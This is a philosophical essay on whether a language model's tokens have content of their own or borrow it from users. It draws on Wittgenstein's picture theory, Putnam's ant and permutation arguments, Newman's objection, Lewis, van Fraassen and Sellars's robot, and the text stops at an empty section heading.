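# Can a language-using system's tokens picture the world, or does the picturing belong to their users?

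## What a token is, what its content is, and who counts as its user

Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality." A belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything (Dennett and Haugeland, *Intentionality*, 1987). Words can also be about things. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about a man who died in 1821 and an island off Tuscany, wherever the page is. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes marks about something. Some point to how the marks are arranged, what caused them or what function they serve, while others point to the people who write and read them. Language models, which are computer programs that produce text by predicting how a given text will continue, add new cases to this dispute because they produce fluent sentences that no human composed.

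The word "intentionality", meaning aboutness, comes from a Latin verb for aiming or stretching towards something, and is easily confused with "intention". Intentions have aboutness, but so do beliefs, hopes and fears, and Speaks (2007) stresses in *Intentionality* that intentions hold no special place among them. Aboutness also doesn't require its object to exist. People once had beliefs about phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists wrongly thought escaped from burning things, and the name "Zeus" purports to pick someone out although Zeus never existed.

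### Types and tokens

In *Types and Tokens*, Liebesman (2026) starts with a note to his daughter: "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if we count types ("remember" and "homework") and four if we count tokens, because "homework" occurs three times. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced the terms in 1906 using the example of "the", which is a single English word but appears about twenty times on an ordinary page. Most philosophers take a type to be abstract. A token is a particular thing or event with a place and a time, such as a patch of ink, a row of lit pixels or a burst of sound.

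Whole sentences have types and tokens too. Ten thousand copies of a biography may contain ten thousand tokens of "Napoleon was exiled to Elba", all of the same type. A schoolchild may write another token to practise joined-up letters, without thinking about Napoleon. So a dictionary and a grammar, which describe types, don't settle what role a token has on a particular occasion.

Engineers use "token" for the units that a language model's software cuts text into. These can be whole words, pieces of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. This usage fits the distinction between types and tokens well enough, because the model's vocabulary is a list of types and each position in a text holds a token of one of them.

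### Content, reference and truth

The reference of a word is what it picks out. The name "Napoleon" refers to the man. The reference of a predicate such as "was exiled to Elba" is harder to identify. A standard treatment, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010), makes it a function, which is a rule that takes an input to an output. This function takes a person and returns "true" if that person went into exile on Elba and "false" if not. Its output for Napoleon is the truth-value of the sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba".

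A word's meaning includes more than its reference. The philosopher W. V. Quine used "cordate" for an animal with a heart and "renate" for an animal with kidneys. If every animal with one organ also has the other, the two words have the same reference. Yet "all cordates are cordates" is trivial, while "all cordates are renates" is a zoological claim that someone could doubt. The two sentences differ in content, which is what a sign represents and therefore what would make it true or false. On the usual view content determines reference, but a sign can have content and refer to nothing, which is how Speaks suggests treating "Zeus".

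A sentence's truth conditions are the circumstances in which it would be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the truth of the belief that today is sunny depends both on the weather and on the belief being about sunshine rather than, say, heat. "Napoleon was exiled to Malta" has content, but it is false because he wasn't exiled there. Falsehood of this kind presupposes aboutness, since a sentence must be about Napoleon to be wrong about him.

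### What a sign means, and what makes it mean that

In Pig Latin, a children's game that rearranges English words, "ohsnay" means snow. The philosopher David Kaplan used this example to separate the semantic fact that "ohsnay" means snow from the reasons it does, which lie in history and the habits of the people who play the game. Philosophers now call the study of such reasons metasemantics. A sign's meaning and the reasons it has that meaning are easy to confuse when the sign comes from a machine. Anyone who reads English can say what "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" means in a chatbot's window, without knowing whether it has that meaning because of something about the chatbot, because of something about English, or only because someone is reading it.

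Answers usually begin by distinguishing original from derived content. Speaks gives the example of a map of South Bend, Indiana, on which a curving blue stripe stands for the St. Joseph River. The stripe has derived content because it is about the river only through mapmakers' and travellers' use of it, and under another convention it could have stood for a railway. Original content does not depend on another's use or interpretation. Many philosophers hold that human thoughts have original content and that sentences, maps and instruments derive their content from those thoughts.

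The chapter *Teleosemantics* (2016) sets out a regress argument for positing original content somewhere. Suppose that a sentence about Elvis visiting Paris has its truth condition because speakers connect it with the thought that Elvis visited Paris. We must then explain what gives the thought its truth condition. If a further thought interprets it, the same question arises about that thought, and so on without end. The argument shows that interpretation cannot be the source of all content, but not that the series can stop only in minds.

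A thermometer is a less clear case than a map. The height of its mercury varies with temperature by physical law, whether or not anyone looks, and the philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of content on such relations. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* notes that if temperature and atmospheric pressure varied together by law, the same column would indicate both. The makers' scale and the readers' purposes are needed to single out temperature as what the instrument is for. So the mercury needs no user to vary with temperature, but part of what people ordinarily call the thermometer's reading depends on one.

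John Searle argues that any content a computer's symbols have is derived. Dennett denies that there is a sharp line between derived and original content, arguing that natural selection produced the supposedly original kind.

### Four candidates for the user

If a token's content derives from use, someone or something must use it, most obviously an individual human writer or reader. In Paul Grice's analysis, the best-known account of the writer's or speaker's part, a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends her audience to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to base the belief on that recognition. The analysis has trouble with reminders, where the audience already holds the belief, and with words used in private thought, where there is no audience. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* traces the content of a book's sentences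 to the minds of both the author and the readers. Which of them one names matters little for an ordinary book, but it matters a good deal for a chatbot's sentence, which has a human reader but perhaps no writer with the kind of intentions Grice required.

A language community is a different sort of user. David Lewis held that a sentence has its meaning in a population because members, by convention, utter it only if they believe a certain thing and come to believe that thing when they hear another member utter it. No individual has to decide what a word means. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives the example of "sus", short for "suspicious", which no committee adopted but which spread after young people began to say it. If the community is the user that counts, a token of "Elba" may refer to the island whatever its producer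 knows or intends, provided it is a token of the community's word. It is debatable whether a string of letters from a machine is such a token.

One might also treat the system that emits a token as its user, since what a chatbot prints shapes what it prints next. Dennett and Haugeland describe a natural objection to this idea. If an encyclopedia were loaded into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive visitor might suppose that a person was at the other end. According to the objection, however, the machine is a tool, and its answers are about things only because of what people do with them. Dennett and Haugeland add that this reasoning, though persuasive, is "not really an argument". It relies on the premise that the machine has no goals except those that people lend it, so it won't convince someone who thinks a particular machine has its own goals.

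The remaining candidate for a token's user is a part of a system. Ruth Millikan describes a representation as standing between a producer, the mechanism that makes it, and a consumer, the mechanism whose behaviour it guides. A household thermostat is a rough example. A metal strip bends as the room cools, and a switch that responds to the bend turns on the heating, without understanding anything and without anyone looking at the strip. Millikan also requires the producer and consumer to have functions that come from a history of selection, so that there is something each is supposed to do. In a language model, a component in a late stage of processing could be the consumer of a state that an earlier stage produced, and the content of that state would not depend on the person reading the screen.

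### How a language model produces text

When a model receives the input "Napoleon was exiled to", it follows a six-step procedure, which Schüle (2024) describes in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*.

1. The software cuts the text into tokens, here "Napoleon", "was", "exiled" and "to". Real systems often split rarer words into pieces.
2. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Training has given words that occur in similar surroundings similar vectors.
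3. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention adjusts the vector at one position in the light of vectors at other positions, so that "play" in "the children play" ends up with different numbers from "play" in "theatrical play". The numerical states that arise along the way are the model's activations.
4. From the final activations the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. It might give "Elba" 0.6 and "Saint", the start of "Saint Helena", 0.3, and spread the rest thinly (the figures are invented).
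5. A sampling procedure picks one token in accordance with the probabilities, which is why the same question can get different answers on different days.
6. The software adds that token to the text and goes through the steps again, until it reaches a stopping point.

In symbols, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

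The model retrieves no record of Napoleon's life unless its designers have attached a search tool. The probability of "Elba" depends only on the input and the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms the data it receives.

Training sets those parameters in two main phases. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of existing text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually comes next, then alters the parameters slightly to make that token more probable in such a context. Because the text is the only standard, an error in pretraining is different from a false statement. If a careless web page has "Napoleon was exiled to Malta", the algorithm pushes the model towards "Malta" on that occasion and counts "Elba" as a mistake, even though Napoleon was in fact exiled to Elba.

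Later training uses a different standard. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and an algorithm changes the parameters to make the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. The judges may reward accuracy, but they may also reward politeness or a confident tone.

Schüle thinks that this later phase matters little for content. He argues that it adjusts the output without greatly changing the internal representations, and that earlier GPT models showed similar semantic abilities before developers applied such methods. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that it can matter a great deal, because feedback gives a model's internal states a history of causal relations to the world that text prediction might not supply by itself. The disagreement partly depends on what determines content. If content depends on what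 a state was selected to do, a small change to the state could still make a large difference to its content, whereas if content depends only on how the states are arranged among themselves, Schüle's point is the stronger one. His evidence, however, comes from models that are now several generations old.

### Three bearers of content and two tests

People who ask whether a chatbot's words are about anything may mean the printed words, the activations, or the whole system. The printed words belong to a public language and have human readers. Almost nobody reads the activations, and no community has conventions for them. Only the whole system could conceivably believe or assert something. An answer for one need not apply to the others. Coelho Mollo and Millière, for instance, argue that some models' internal states can connect with the world in the right way, but decline to claim that the models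 understand language or know what they mean. Similarly, "Elba" on a screen could refer to the island, thanks to English speakers, even if no activation behind it represented an island.

Two tests help sort such claims. The first is whether the thing can misrepresent. Smoke is a sign of fire in the sense that where there is smoke there is fire, so it cannot be wrong. A fuel gauge has the job of showing the level in the tank, so it can be wrong if it sticks at "full". The error must be about what the thing represents, so a malfunction is not enough. A failing heart does its job badly, but it does not misrepresent blood. Tyler Burge makes a related objection to theories that derive content from biological function, arguing that failing to perform a function is a practical failure, which is different from being inaccurate. A claim that an activation represents Elba must therefore explain what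 would make it an inaccurate representation of Elba, rather than an accurate representation of something else or a fault in the machinery.

The other test is whether the thing would still represent if its human interpreters were gone. As Coelho Mollo and Millière put it, the worry about older, symbol-based programs is that no meaning is left once the interpreter is removed. A map in a world without people would still match the streets, but on the usual view nothing would make its blue stripe stand for the river. For a language model, the test should suppose that the interpreters vanish tomorrow, not that they never existed, since without people there would have been no text to train it on. Even a model that passes may owe its content to what people once wrote or rewarded. Such content might still count as derived under Speaks's definition, which reserves original intentionality for what cannot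 be explained through other intentional phenomena.

Neither test can replace the other. The sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Malta" misrepresents where he was exiled, yet it seems to need its readers or its language community in order to be about Napoleon. Smoke in an uninhabited forest reliably accompanies fire with no one there to interpret it, but it cannot misrepresent anything.

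## A model of a road accident in court, and an ant's drawing of Churchill

On 29 September 1914 the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in his wartime notebooks, *Tagebücher 1914-1916*, about a Paris court that used dolls and other small objects to show how a car accident had happened. He wrote that in a sentence we put a world together experimentally, much as the court did, and things may or may not really be arranged as the pieces are. He then drew two men fencing. If the man on the right stands for A and the man on the left for B, the drawing can mean that A is fencing with B, whether or not they ever fenced. The next day he asked himself how a picture could show a relation that does not exist.

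### How a picture represents

In *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Wittgenstein turned the comparison into a general account of sentences. He starts with pictures, which for him include models. Each element of a picture stands for an object, so one toy car stands for the taxi in the accident and another for the van. The toys picture nothing while they lie in their box. Once someone has set them out, the fact that they are arranged in a certain way represents that the vehicles were arranged in a corresponding way. A picture, for Wittgenstein, is therefore a fact, not a thing. He had already noted in 1914 that a name does not picture what it names, and that a simple sign can be neither true nor false. For a day or two he worried about a code in which the single word "Kilo" meant "I am well". He concluded that people can assign one sign to the sense of a whole sentence, but that a thought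 which agrees or disagrees with reality must have parts.

Toy cars can stand behind or beside one another, and so can real cars. Wittgenstein calls this shared range of possibilities the picture's "form of representation". A spatial picture can represent anything spatial, and a coloured one anything coloured. Every picture, however unlike its subject it looks, has at least logical form in common with it. This requires the picture to have as many distinguishable parts as the situation, and the parts must be able to combine in matching ways. A picture considered in this respect is a logical picture. For example, a musical score, the groove of a gramophone record and the sound waves in a concert hall have little visible likeness but the same structure, because a general rule, the "law of projection", leads from each to the others.

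A picture's sense is what it represents, and it has that sense whether it is true or false. We have to compare it with reality to find out which, since no picture is true by itself. This is how Wittgenstein answered his question about relations that do not exist. The toys on the table have real distances between them, even though the corresponding distance in the street may not exist. A model that puts the taxi on the wrong side of the road is a false picture of that taxi, not a true picture of some other accident. Unlike smoke, then, pictures in this sense can misrepresent.

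Sentences are pictures too, on this account, though printed words hide the fact. Wittgenstein suggests imagining a sentence made of tables, chairs and books, whose positions in the room would express its sense. In "the taxi hit the van" the order of the words does the same work, and if we exchange the two nouns we get another sentence out of the same words. This also explains how people understand sentences that they have never met. Someone has to explain the names to them, but the way the names are combined then shows the rest. (Strictly, the names of the *Tractatus* stand for simple objects, of which Wittgenstein gave no examples, and words such as "taxi" would give way to such names under a complete analysis.)

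A picture must share the form of what it depicts, and its elements must also stand for particular objects. Wittgenstein counted these co-ordinations as part of the picture, calling them "the feelers of its elements with which the picture touches reality". The image of feelers comes from a notebook entry of 15 October 1914, where he wrote that a sentence can model a situation only because someone has arbitrarily assigned objects to its elements. In this image, a sentence that names nothing in particular, such as "something has some property", has drawn in all its feelers. He wondered in the same entry whether the image was right. The *Tractatus* keeps it but says very little about what connects the elements to objects. Wilfrid Sellars later tried to revise the picture theory so that natural facts alone would connect them.

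### One arrangement of toys, several pictures

Suppose two toy cars stand on the table in court, the red one 20 centimetres behind the blue one. The red car weighs 70 grams and the blue one 60. The court has agreed that the red car stands for the taxi and the blue car for the van. In the accident, the taxi was 10 metres behind the van. Both vehicles were white, and the taxi was travelling at 70 kilometres an hour and the van at 40.

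| Feature that the court projects | Rule | What the toys then show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | One centimetre for every half metre | The taxi was 10 metres behind the van | True |
| Colour | Each toy has its vehicle's colour | The taxi was red and the van blue | False |
| Weight | One gram for every kilometre an hour | The taxi was doing 70 and the van 60 | False |
| Weight | The heavier toy for the faster vehicle | The taxi was faster than the van | True |

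The toys are arranged the same way in every row, but the arrangement is true under one rule and false under another. Even a rule based only on weight can make it true or false, depending on how precisely the court reads the weights. If the court keeps the rule for position but lets the red car stand for the van, the toys show the van behind the taxi, which is false. Most visitors would assume that position is what matters, since people normally use toy cars that way, but nothing on the table requires this. If the court wrote its rule on a card and put it with the cars, the card would be another object on the table, and somebody would still have to apply the rule.

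Wittgenstein made a similar point about sentences in remark 3.13 of the *Tractatus*. On his account, a sentence contains only the form of its sense and the possibility of expressing that sense, not yet the content. It needs a "method of projection" to represent a particular situation.

### Who projects the sign

In remark 3.11, the method of projection is "the thinking of the sense of the proposition". A proposition is a sign together with its projective relation to the world. Commentators disagree about whether this thinking is a mental act that gives an otherwise meaningless sign its sense. If it is, the picturing belongs to the individual user's mind. If it just means using the sign according to its rules, the picturing belongs to a practice, and a sentence can be about a taxi without anyone performing a private mental act.

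Norman Malcolm held the mental view in its simplest form. Nomura, in *Against the Psychologistic Reading of the Tractatus 3.11*, breaks Malcolm's interpretation into three steps: a mental element means an object by its own nature, a convention ties a word to that element, and the word thereby comes to mean the object. Malcolm relied on a 1919 letter in which Wittgenstein told Bertrand Russell that thoughts consist of "psychical constituents that have the same sort of relation to reality as words". P. M. S. Hacker defends a version without inherently meaningful mental items, in which the user's acts of meaning link names to objects.

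The letter to Russell raises a difficulty for Malcolm. Cora Diamond, in a chapter of Pichler and Säätelä's collection *Wittgenstein* (2005), credits Hacker with seeing that if the parts of a thought relate to reality as words do, they can't have a special built-in meaning from which words get theirs. Aalto, in *Thoughts of the Tractatus*, adds that a mental structure with the same form as the sentence would explain nothing. She compares appealing to one to buying several copies of a newspaper to check that its story is true, an example she takes from Wittgenstein's later work.

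Hidé Ishiguro, Brian McGuinness and Peter Winch looked instead to the role that a name has in sentences. On their reading, for a name to stand for an object is for it to have a certain rule-governed use, so no one attaches the name to the object before using it. They could point to the remarks that a name has meaning only in a sentence and that a sign fixes a logical form only together with its application. Winch also followed Rush Rhees in objecting to the 1961 English translation, whose phrase "to think of the sense of the proposition" makes it look as if thinking explains projection. Rhees thought instead that projection explains what it is to think a sense.

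The *Prototractatus*, an early draft of the book, does not settle the dispute. In it, the method of projection is the manner of applying the sign, and applying the sign is thinking its sense. de Queiroz (2025), in *From the Notebooks to the Investigations and Beyond*, sets these lines beside other early remarks, some from 1915, that link a sign's meaning to its application. Diamond notes that Winch and Hacker each cited the draft as decisive, but for opposite conclusions. Equating applying a sign with thinking its sense leaves open which explains the other. Diamond's own solution is to take "thinking" in an impersonal sense that the *Tractatus* has already introduced, in which a thought thinks a situation by being a logical picture of it, just as a picture represents one. On this reading, remark 3.11 describes using a sign as a picture, without referring to mental processes. She also points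 out that it is the only passage in the book that even seems to make meaning depend on such processes, which is a weak basis for a whole theory of mind.

The use reading has its own difficulty. In "Green is green", one of Wittgenstein's examples, we can tell from the words' different roles that the first names a person and the last a colour. But Diamond imagines a speaker and a hearer who both know two men with that surname, Felix Green and Julien Green. Anything we can sensibly say about Felix, we can also sensibly say about Julien. So the rules for combining words determine what kind of thing a name stands for, but not which one. Wittgenstein allowed that two objects may have the same logical form and differ only in being different objects. Hacker concludes that a mental link must determine which object a name stands for.

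That conclusion is too quick. A mental act that fixed "Green" on Felix would itself have to be about Felix and not Julien, which brings back the question we began with. People usually settle who is meant by adding "the one who lives next door" or by pointing, and these are uses of words and gestures, although they aren't rules of grammar. Diamond draws on an unpublished essay by Warren Goldfarb, who argues that the dilemma comes from picturing the objects in one place, the names in another, and ourselves outside both, needing to join them up. We can make sense of two objects of the same form only in language, where we already have ways to tell things apart. This seems right about how speakers avoid confusion, but it less clearly explains how a language came to have names for these objects and no others.

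Nomura observes that remark 3.11 is circular if giving a sentence its meaning consists in thinking of its meaning. He avoids the circularity by distinguishing what an expression means in the language from what a speaker means by it on an occasion. A speaker means something by applying a sentence that already has a meaning in the language. On this view, the language community comes before the individual's thinking, which Nomura regards as a kind of inner utterance that draws on what the community supplies.

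### A picture does not fix its own application

The later Wittgenstein found a flaw in the idea that anything before the mind could do the projecting. In remarks 139 to 141 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he supposes that a drawing of a cube comes before your mind when you hear the word "cube". If you then call a triangular prism a cube, this seems to conflict with the drawing, but you can easily think of a method of projection on which the drawing fits the prism. The drawing suggests a certain use of the word, but you could have used it differently. He also describes there a picture of an old man climbing a steep path, leaning on a stick. The picture would look the same if the man were sliding downhill in that position, and a Martian might describe it that way.

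Even if the method of projection comes before the mind as well, people can still apply it in different ways. Wittgenstein imagines a diagram of two cubes with lines of projection between them. People can apply this diagram differently, just as they can the card beside the toy cars. Two people may have exactly the same images in mind but go on to apply the word differently, and so mean different things by it. What someone goes on to do is part of the evidence for which method of projection he has in mind.

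The argument counts most against Malcolm's reading of the *Tractatus*, whether or not that reading is correct. Donna Summerfield, another defender of the mental reading, saw that interpreting one sign by another leads to a regress, and argued that the *Tractatus* stops it with a language of thought whose sentences need no interpretation. Aalto objects that what makes these inner sentences special is their logical clarity, which fully analysed sentences of ordinary language would also have. In a manuscript from his transitional period, which de Queiroz quotes, Wittgenstein proposed replacing talk of the "interpretation of symbols" with talk of their use. Interpreting a sign adds another sign, but people can use a sign without adding one, for instance by sending an ambulance to the place where the model shows the van.

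### The ant on the beach

Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), reached a similar result from a case in which no mind could supply a picture. An ant crawls across sand and by chance leaves a track that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and intends nothing. Putnam thought most people would say, on reflection, that the ant has not depicted Churchill. If it has not, resemblance is not sufficient for representation.

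Resemblance isn't necessary for representation either. The printed name "Winston Churchill" refers to Churchill without looking like him. If the ant's track happened to spell out the name, it still would not refer to him. Nelson Goodman had already noticed in *Languages of Art* (1968) that resemblance and representation differ in their logic. If a portrait resembles Churchill, he resembles the portrait to the same degree, but he does not represent it. Everything also resembles itself, but few things represent themselves.

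An artist who draws the same line in order to depict Churchill does depict him, so someone could answer that the ant's track lacks only an intention. Putnam agreed, but pointed out that the artist must be able to think about Churchill to have that intention, so the explanation relies on a thought that is already about him. Resemblance doesn't make a mental image about something either. Putnam imagined people on a planet without trees who find a sheet of paper that looks exactly like a picture of a tree but was made by an accidental paint spill. They may form mental images just like those of someone on Earth who pictures a tree, but theirs aren't images of trees, because nothing connects these people with trees.

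The *Tractatus* can accept all this, because its theory of pictures does not rest on resemblance. On that theory, the parts of the ant's track stand for nothing, since no one has assigned objects to them. If a walker uses the track to show a friend what Churchill looked like, the curve at the top begins to stand for his forehead. The ant example rules out a simpler view, that a thing's shape could by itself make it a picture.

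### Three people and "taller than"

Putnam's permutation argument shows that even in a whole language, with thousands of sentences fitting together rather than one track, the pattern of true and false sentences does not limit each name to one possible bearer. W. V. Quine had used a similar device before him.

A simple language has three names, "Ann", "Bea" and "Cal", and one relation word, "taller than". Ann is the tallest of three people, Bea is next, and Cal is the shortest. Suppose each name shifts to the next person, so that "Ann" refers to Bea, "Bea" to Cal and "Cal" to Ann. If "taller than" kept its meaning, some true sentences would become false. "Bea is taller than Cal", for example, would mean that Cal is taller than Ann. To keep those sentences true, we can make "taller than" stand for a new relation, taller*. The shift puts the people in a cycle, with Ann before Bea, Bea before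 Cal, and Cal before Ann. One person is taller* than another when the person before the first is taller than the person before the second. Bea is therefore taller* than Cal, and Cal is taller* than Ann.

| Sentence | What it means after the change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ann is taller than Bea" | Bea is taller* than Cal | True | True |
| "Bea is taller than Cal" | Cal is taller* than Ann | True | True |
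| "Ann is taller than Cal" | Bea is taller* than Ann | True | True |
| "Cal is taller than Ann" | Ann is taller* than Bea | False | False |

The trick works for any number of things and any relation. If *p* is the permutation that moves the names and *R* is the set of pairs that the relation word originally covers, the new set contains (*p*(x), *p*(y)) exactly when *R* contains (x, y). Suppose "a" first referred to x and "b" to y. Then "a is taller than b" was true when *R* contained (x, y). Now it is true when the new set contains (*p*(x), *p*(y)), which is equivalent. Longer sentences formed with "not" and "and" keep their truth values because their parts do. "Someone is taller than everyone else" also stays true, though Bea now makes it true instead of Ann.

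A change in the facts would not reveal the difference either. If Bea grew taller than Ann, "Ann is taller than Bea" would become false on both the ordinary reading and the new one, because Bea is taller* than Cal only while Ann is taller than Bea. The two readings therefore give every sentence the same truth value in all possible circumstances, even though they assign each name to a different person. Putnam's own example was "A cat is on a mat", which he reinterpreted so that in the actual world "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, while the sentence stays true in exactly the same circumstances as before.

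Surely no one means a relation as absurd as taller* by "taller than". The argument is about what rules taller* out as the meaning, and the pattern of true sentences does not rule it out.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had raised a more basic difficulty in 1928. Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning that it contains relations with a certain pattern, whatever those relations are in themselves. Newman replied that to know this is to know almost nothing, because some relation with the required pattern always exists among any large enough collection of things.

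Ranking Ann, Bea and Cal by height puts one above the other two and the second above the third. If a relation is simply a set of ordered pairs, some relation ranks a teaspoon, Mount Etna and Julius Caesar in the same way, because we can list its pairs: spoon and Etna, spoon and Caesar, Etna and Caesar. Of the 512 possible sets of ordered pairs among three things, six have this pattern. The list of heights therefore corresponds perfectly in structure to the spoon, Etna and Caesar, though no one has compared those three in any respect. Russell conceded this point in a letter to Newman.

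Newman showed that finding even one correspondence between words and things is trivial when any relation may count, whereas the permutation argument starts from one and shows that others are equally good. Saying that a set of signs "has the same structure" as part of the world tells us only that the world contains enough things, unless someone specifies which relations among the things match which relations among the signs. The same holds for a map that a researcher reports inside a neural network. In the courtroom, the rule "one centimetre for every half metre" specified distance as the relation that matters.

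### Causes and natural properties

The most natural reply to Putnam is that causes connect words to things. In Saul Kripke's account, a name refers to the person at the beginning of a chain of uses, which may start with a christening and pass from speaker to speaker. "Ann" refers to Ann because people's use of the name goes back to her and not to Bea. The cyclical reading leaves out this chain, and no chain connects the ant's track to Churchill.

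Putnam answered that "cause" is just another word. If we add "the name 'Ann' refers to whoever stands at the start of its causal chain" to the language, a permutation can reinterpret "refers" and "causal chain" along with everything else so that the added sentence comes out true. David Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), identified the mistake. The causal theorist requires the causal chain itself to run from Ann to the name, whether or not anyone has a word for causal chains, and is not just adding another sentence for the interpretation to make true. Lewis seems clearly right about this, since the steel in a bridge also holds it up whether or not anyone has words to explain how.

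Causes leave other things about depiction unexplained, however. The causes of a photograph of Churchill include his face, the lamp that lit it, the lens and the shop that sold the film, but the photograph depicts only his face. Churchill can also cause a mark that doesn't depict him. If the ant had followed a furrow left in the sand by his walking stick, its track would be evidence of the stick but no more a portrait than before. Models don't need to be caused by what they model, either. The toymaker never saw the taxi, and an engineer can model a bridge that hasn't been built. In such cases, any causal connection runs through the people who decide what the model is for.

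Lewis's own remedy was to distinguish natural properties and relations, which mark real similarities among things, from arbitrary collections. Being taller is fairly natural, unlike being taller* or the relation that ranks a spoon above a volcano. On his view, when several interpretations fit people's use of words equally well, the correct one assigns more natural referents. This restriction would also block Newman's trick, since a relation that is only a list of pairs would no longer count.

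Naturalness settles who the names refer to in some examples but not in others. Suppose that it ties "taller than" to height. No two of our three people are equally tall, so reassigning the names would make some sentence false, and each name has only one possible bearer. But suppose the three sit at a round table, with Ann immediately to the left of Bea, Bea to the left of Cal and Cal to the left of Ann, and the language describes only who sits to the left of whom. Moving every name one seat along now leaves all the truth values unchanged. "Left of" keeps its natural meaning, but that doesn't settle which person each name refers to, because Ann is no more natural than Bea. Adding words for height would remove the symmetry here, but a language may not always contain a word that does so, and the two Greens show how ordinary the problem is. Natural relations and causal chains together deal with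 both examples better than either would alone.

Naturalness can settle which interpretation is correct only for something already in use as a language, so it can't settle whether the ant's track is a sign at all. And if users have settled on an unnatural rule, that rule still determines what their signs represent. If a court lets a toy's weight in grams stand for a vehicle's speed, the method is clumsy, but the toys represent speeds, even though it would be more natural for their positions to stand for the vehicles' positions.

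### Representation as use

These cases point to the conclusion Bas van Fraassen drew in *Scientific Representation* (2008), that nothing is a representation except insofar as someone uses, makes or takes it to represent something as being a certain way. Ronald Giere had given a similar formula in 2004, in which a scientist uses a model to represent part of the world for a purpose. On both accounts, representation is a relation that includes a user. The court uses the toy cars to represent the accident, but no one is using the ant's track to represent Churchill.

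Van Fraassen also thought that this makes the permutation argument harmless. An English speaker who asks whether "Ann" really refers to Ann can't coherently answer that it may refer to Bea, since she uses that name to ask the question. The doubt arises only for someone who looks at a language from outside, as a set of marks that nobody is using. This is close to Goldfarb's diagnosis of the dispute over the *Tractatus*. Van Fraassen's reply explains why the rival readings never trouble a speaker in practice. But it offers little help to an observer who has good reason to look from outside, for example when deciding whether some marks are in use as a language.

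Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen accepted in 2006 that anything can represent anything, which seems to follow if use is what matters. They argued that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if you and your companion agree that it does, and that the only deep question is how the thoughts behind the agreement get their content. Mauricio Suárez had argued in 2004 that a representation must also allow a competent user to draw conclusions about its object. A lawyer can work out from the toy cars whether the taxi driver had time to brake, but she can work out nothing about the length of Madagascar's coastline from the salt shaker. On this view, structure matters but is not the source of aboutness. The users' practice settles what the toys are and which of their features count, and the arrangement of the toys then determines which conclusions one can draw.

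The remaining question is who can be a user. A person who uses a model to represent an accident has thoughts about the accident, and thoughts seem to be representations. If van Fraassen's thesis covers thoughts, someone must use them too, and the regress of interpretations returns. If it covers only models, pictures and words, it doesn't explain how people's thoughts are about anything. Wittgenstein's later remarks suggest a way to avoid both problems, because acting on a sign in a practice needn't involve a further act of interpreting it. But then the user may not have to be a person. Foraging ants follow scent trails that other ants have laid between the nest and food, and a trail can lead them to a place where the food is gone. No ant takes the trail to represent anything in the way a court takes a toy to represent a taxi. If following the trail still counts as using it, behaviour can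 end the regress. If it doesn't, the thesis can explain how the toy cars came to be about the taxi only by assuming that the lawyers' thoughts were already about it.

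## Sellars's robot that records its surroundings

An ant that follows a scent trail uses a sign without taking it to stand for anything. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) imagined a machine that does the same with something closer to sentences. He hoped for a realism based on science that would still "save the appearances" (his phrase, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*). He used the machine to explain how a purely physical system could contain a picture of the world.

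Sellars described the robot in "Being and Being Known" (1960) as an "anthropoid robot of the future". It sends out high-frequency radiation, and the echoes vary with the shapes and positions of nearby objects. It responds to each pattern of echoes by printing a "sentence", such as "Triangular object at place p, time t", on a tape that it can scan again later. The description doesn't require the robot to understand what it prints, or anyone else to read it.

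The robot also prints new sentences based on those already on its tape. *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy* (Koons and Sachs, 2022) quotes passages from the paper in which Sellars supposes that the tape contains several pairs of sentences, each recording lightning at one place and time and thunder a certain distance away and a certain time later. If no pair records lightning followed by "peace", the robot prints the generalisation that whenever there is lightning, thunder follows at that distance and delay. If the delay is six seconds and lightning flashes at noon, the robot will print a sentence about thunder at six seconds past noon before any thunder has reached it. The wiring must also cancel the generalisation if a later pair conflicts with it. The tape can also hold sentences of the form "Whenever I am in circumstances C, I shall do A", and when the robot prints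 "I shall now do A", it does A.

As the robot explores, the tape becomes a more and more detailed picture of its environment. The patterns on the tape picture the environment only because of how the robot's other parts add them, scan them and respond to them. Sellars calls this the "method of projection", a phrase he takes from Wittgenstein. These physical habits depend in the end on the robot's wiring. He compares the tape to a gramophone record, whose groove pictures the music only given the procedures for making and playing records. Wittgenstein's commentators disagreed about whether a mental act projects a sentence onto the world, but in the robot, machinery does the projecting.

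Koons and Sachs explain why the robot's causal machinery matters. Suppose one list contains ten marks and another contains ten objects, with no causal connection between the lists. The marks can be paired one-to-one with the objects in 3,628,800 ways. Pairing the first mark with the first object seems natural only because of how we write lists. In the robot, by contrast, a particular object's echoes cause a particular mark, which later affects how the robot behaves towards that object.

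### Picturing and signifying

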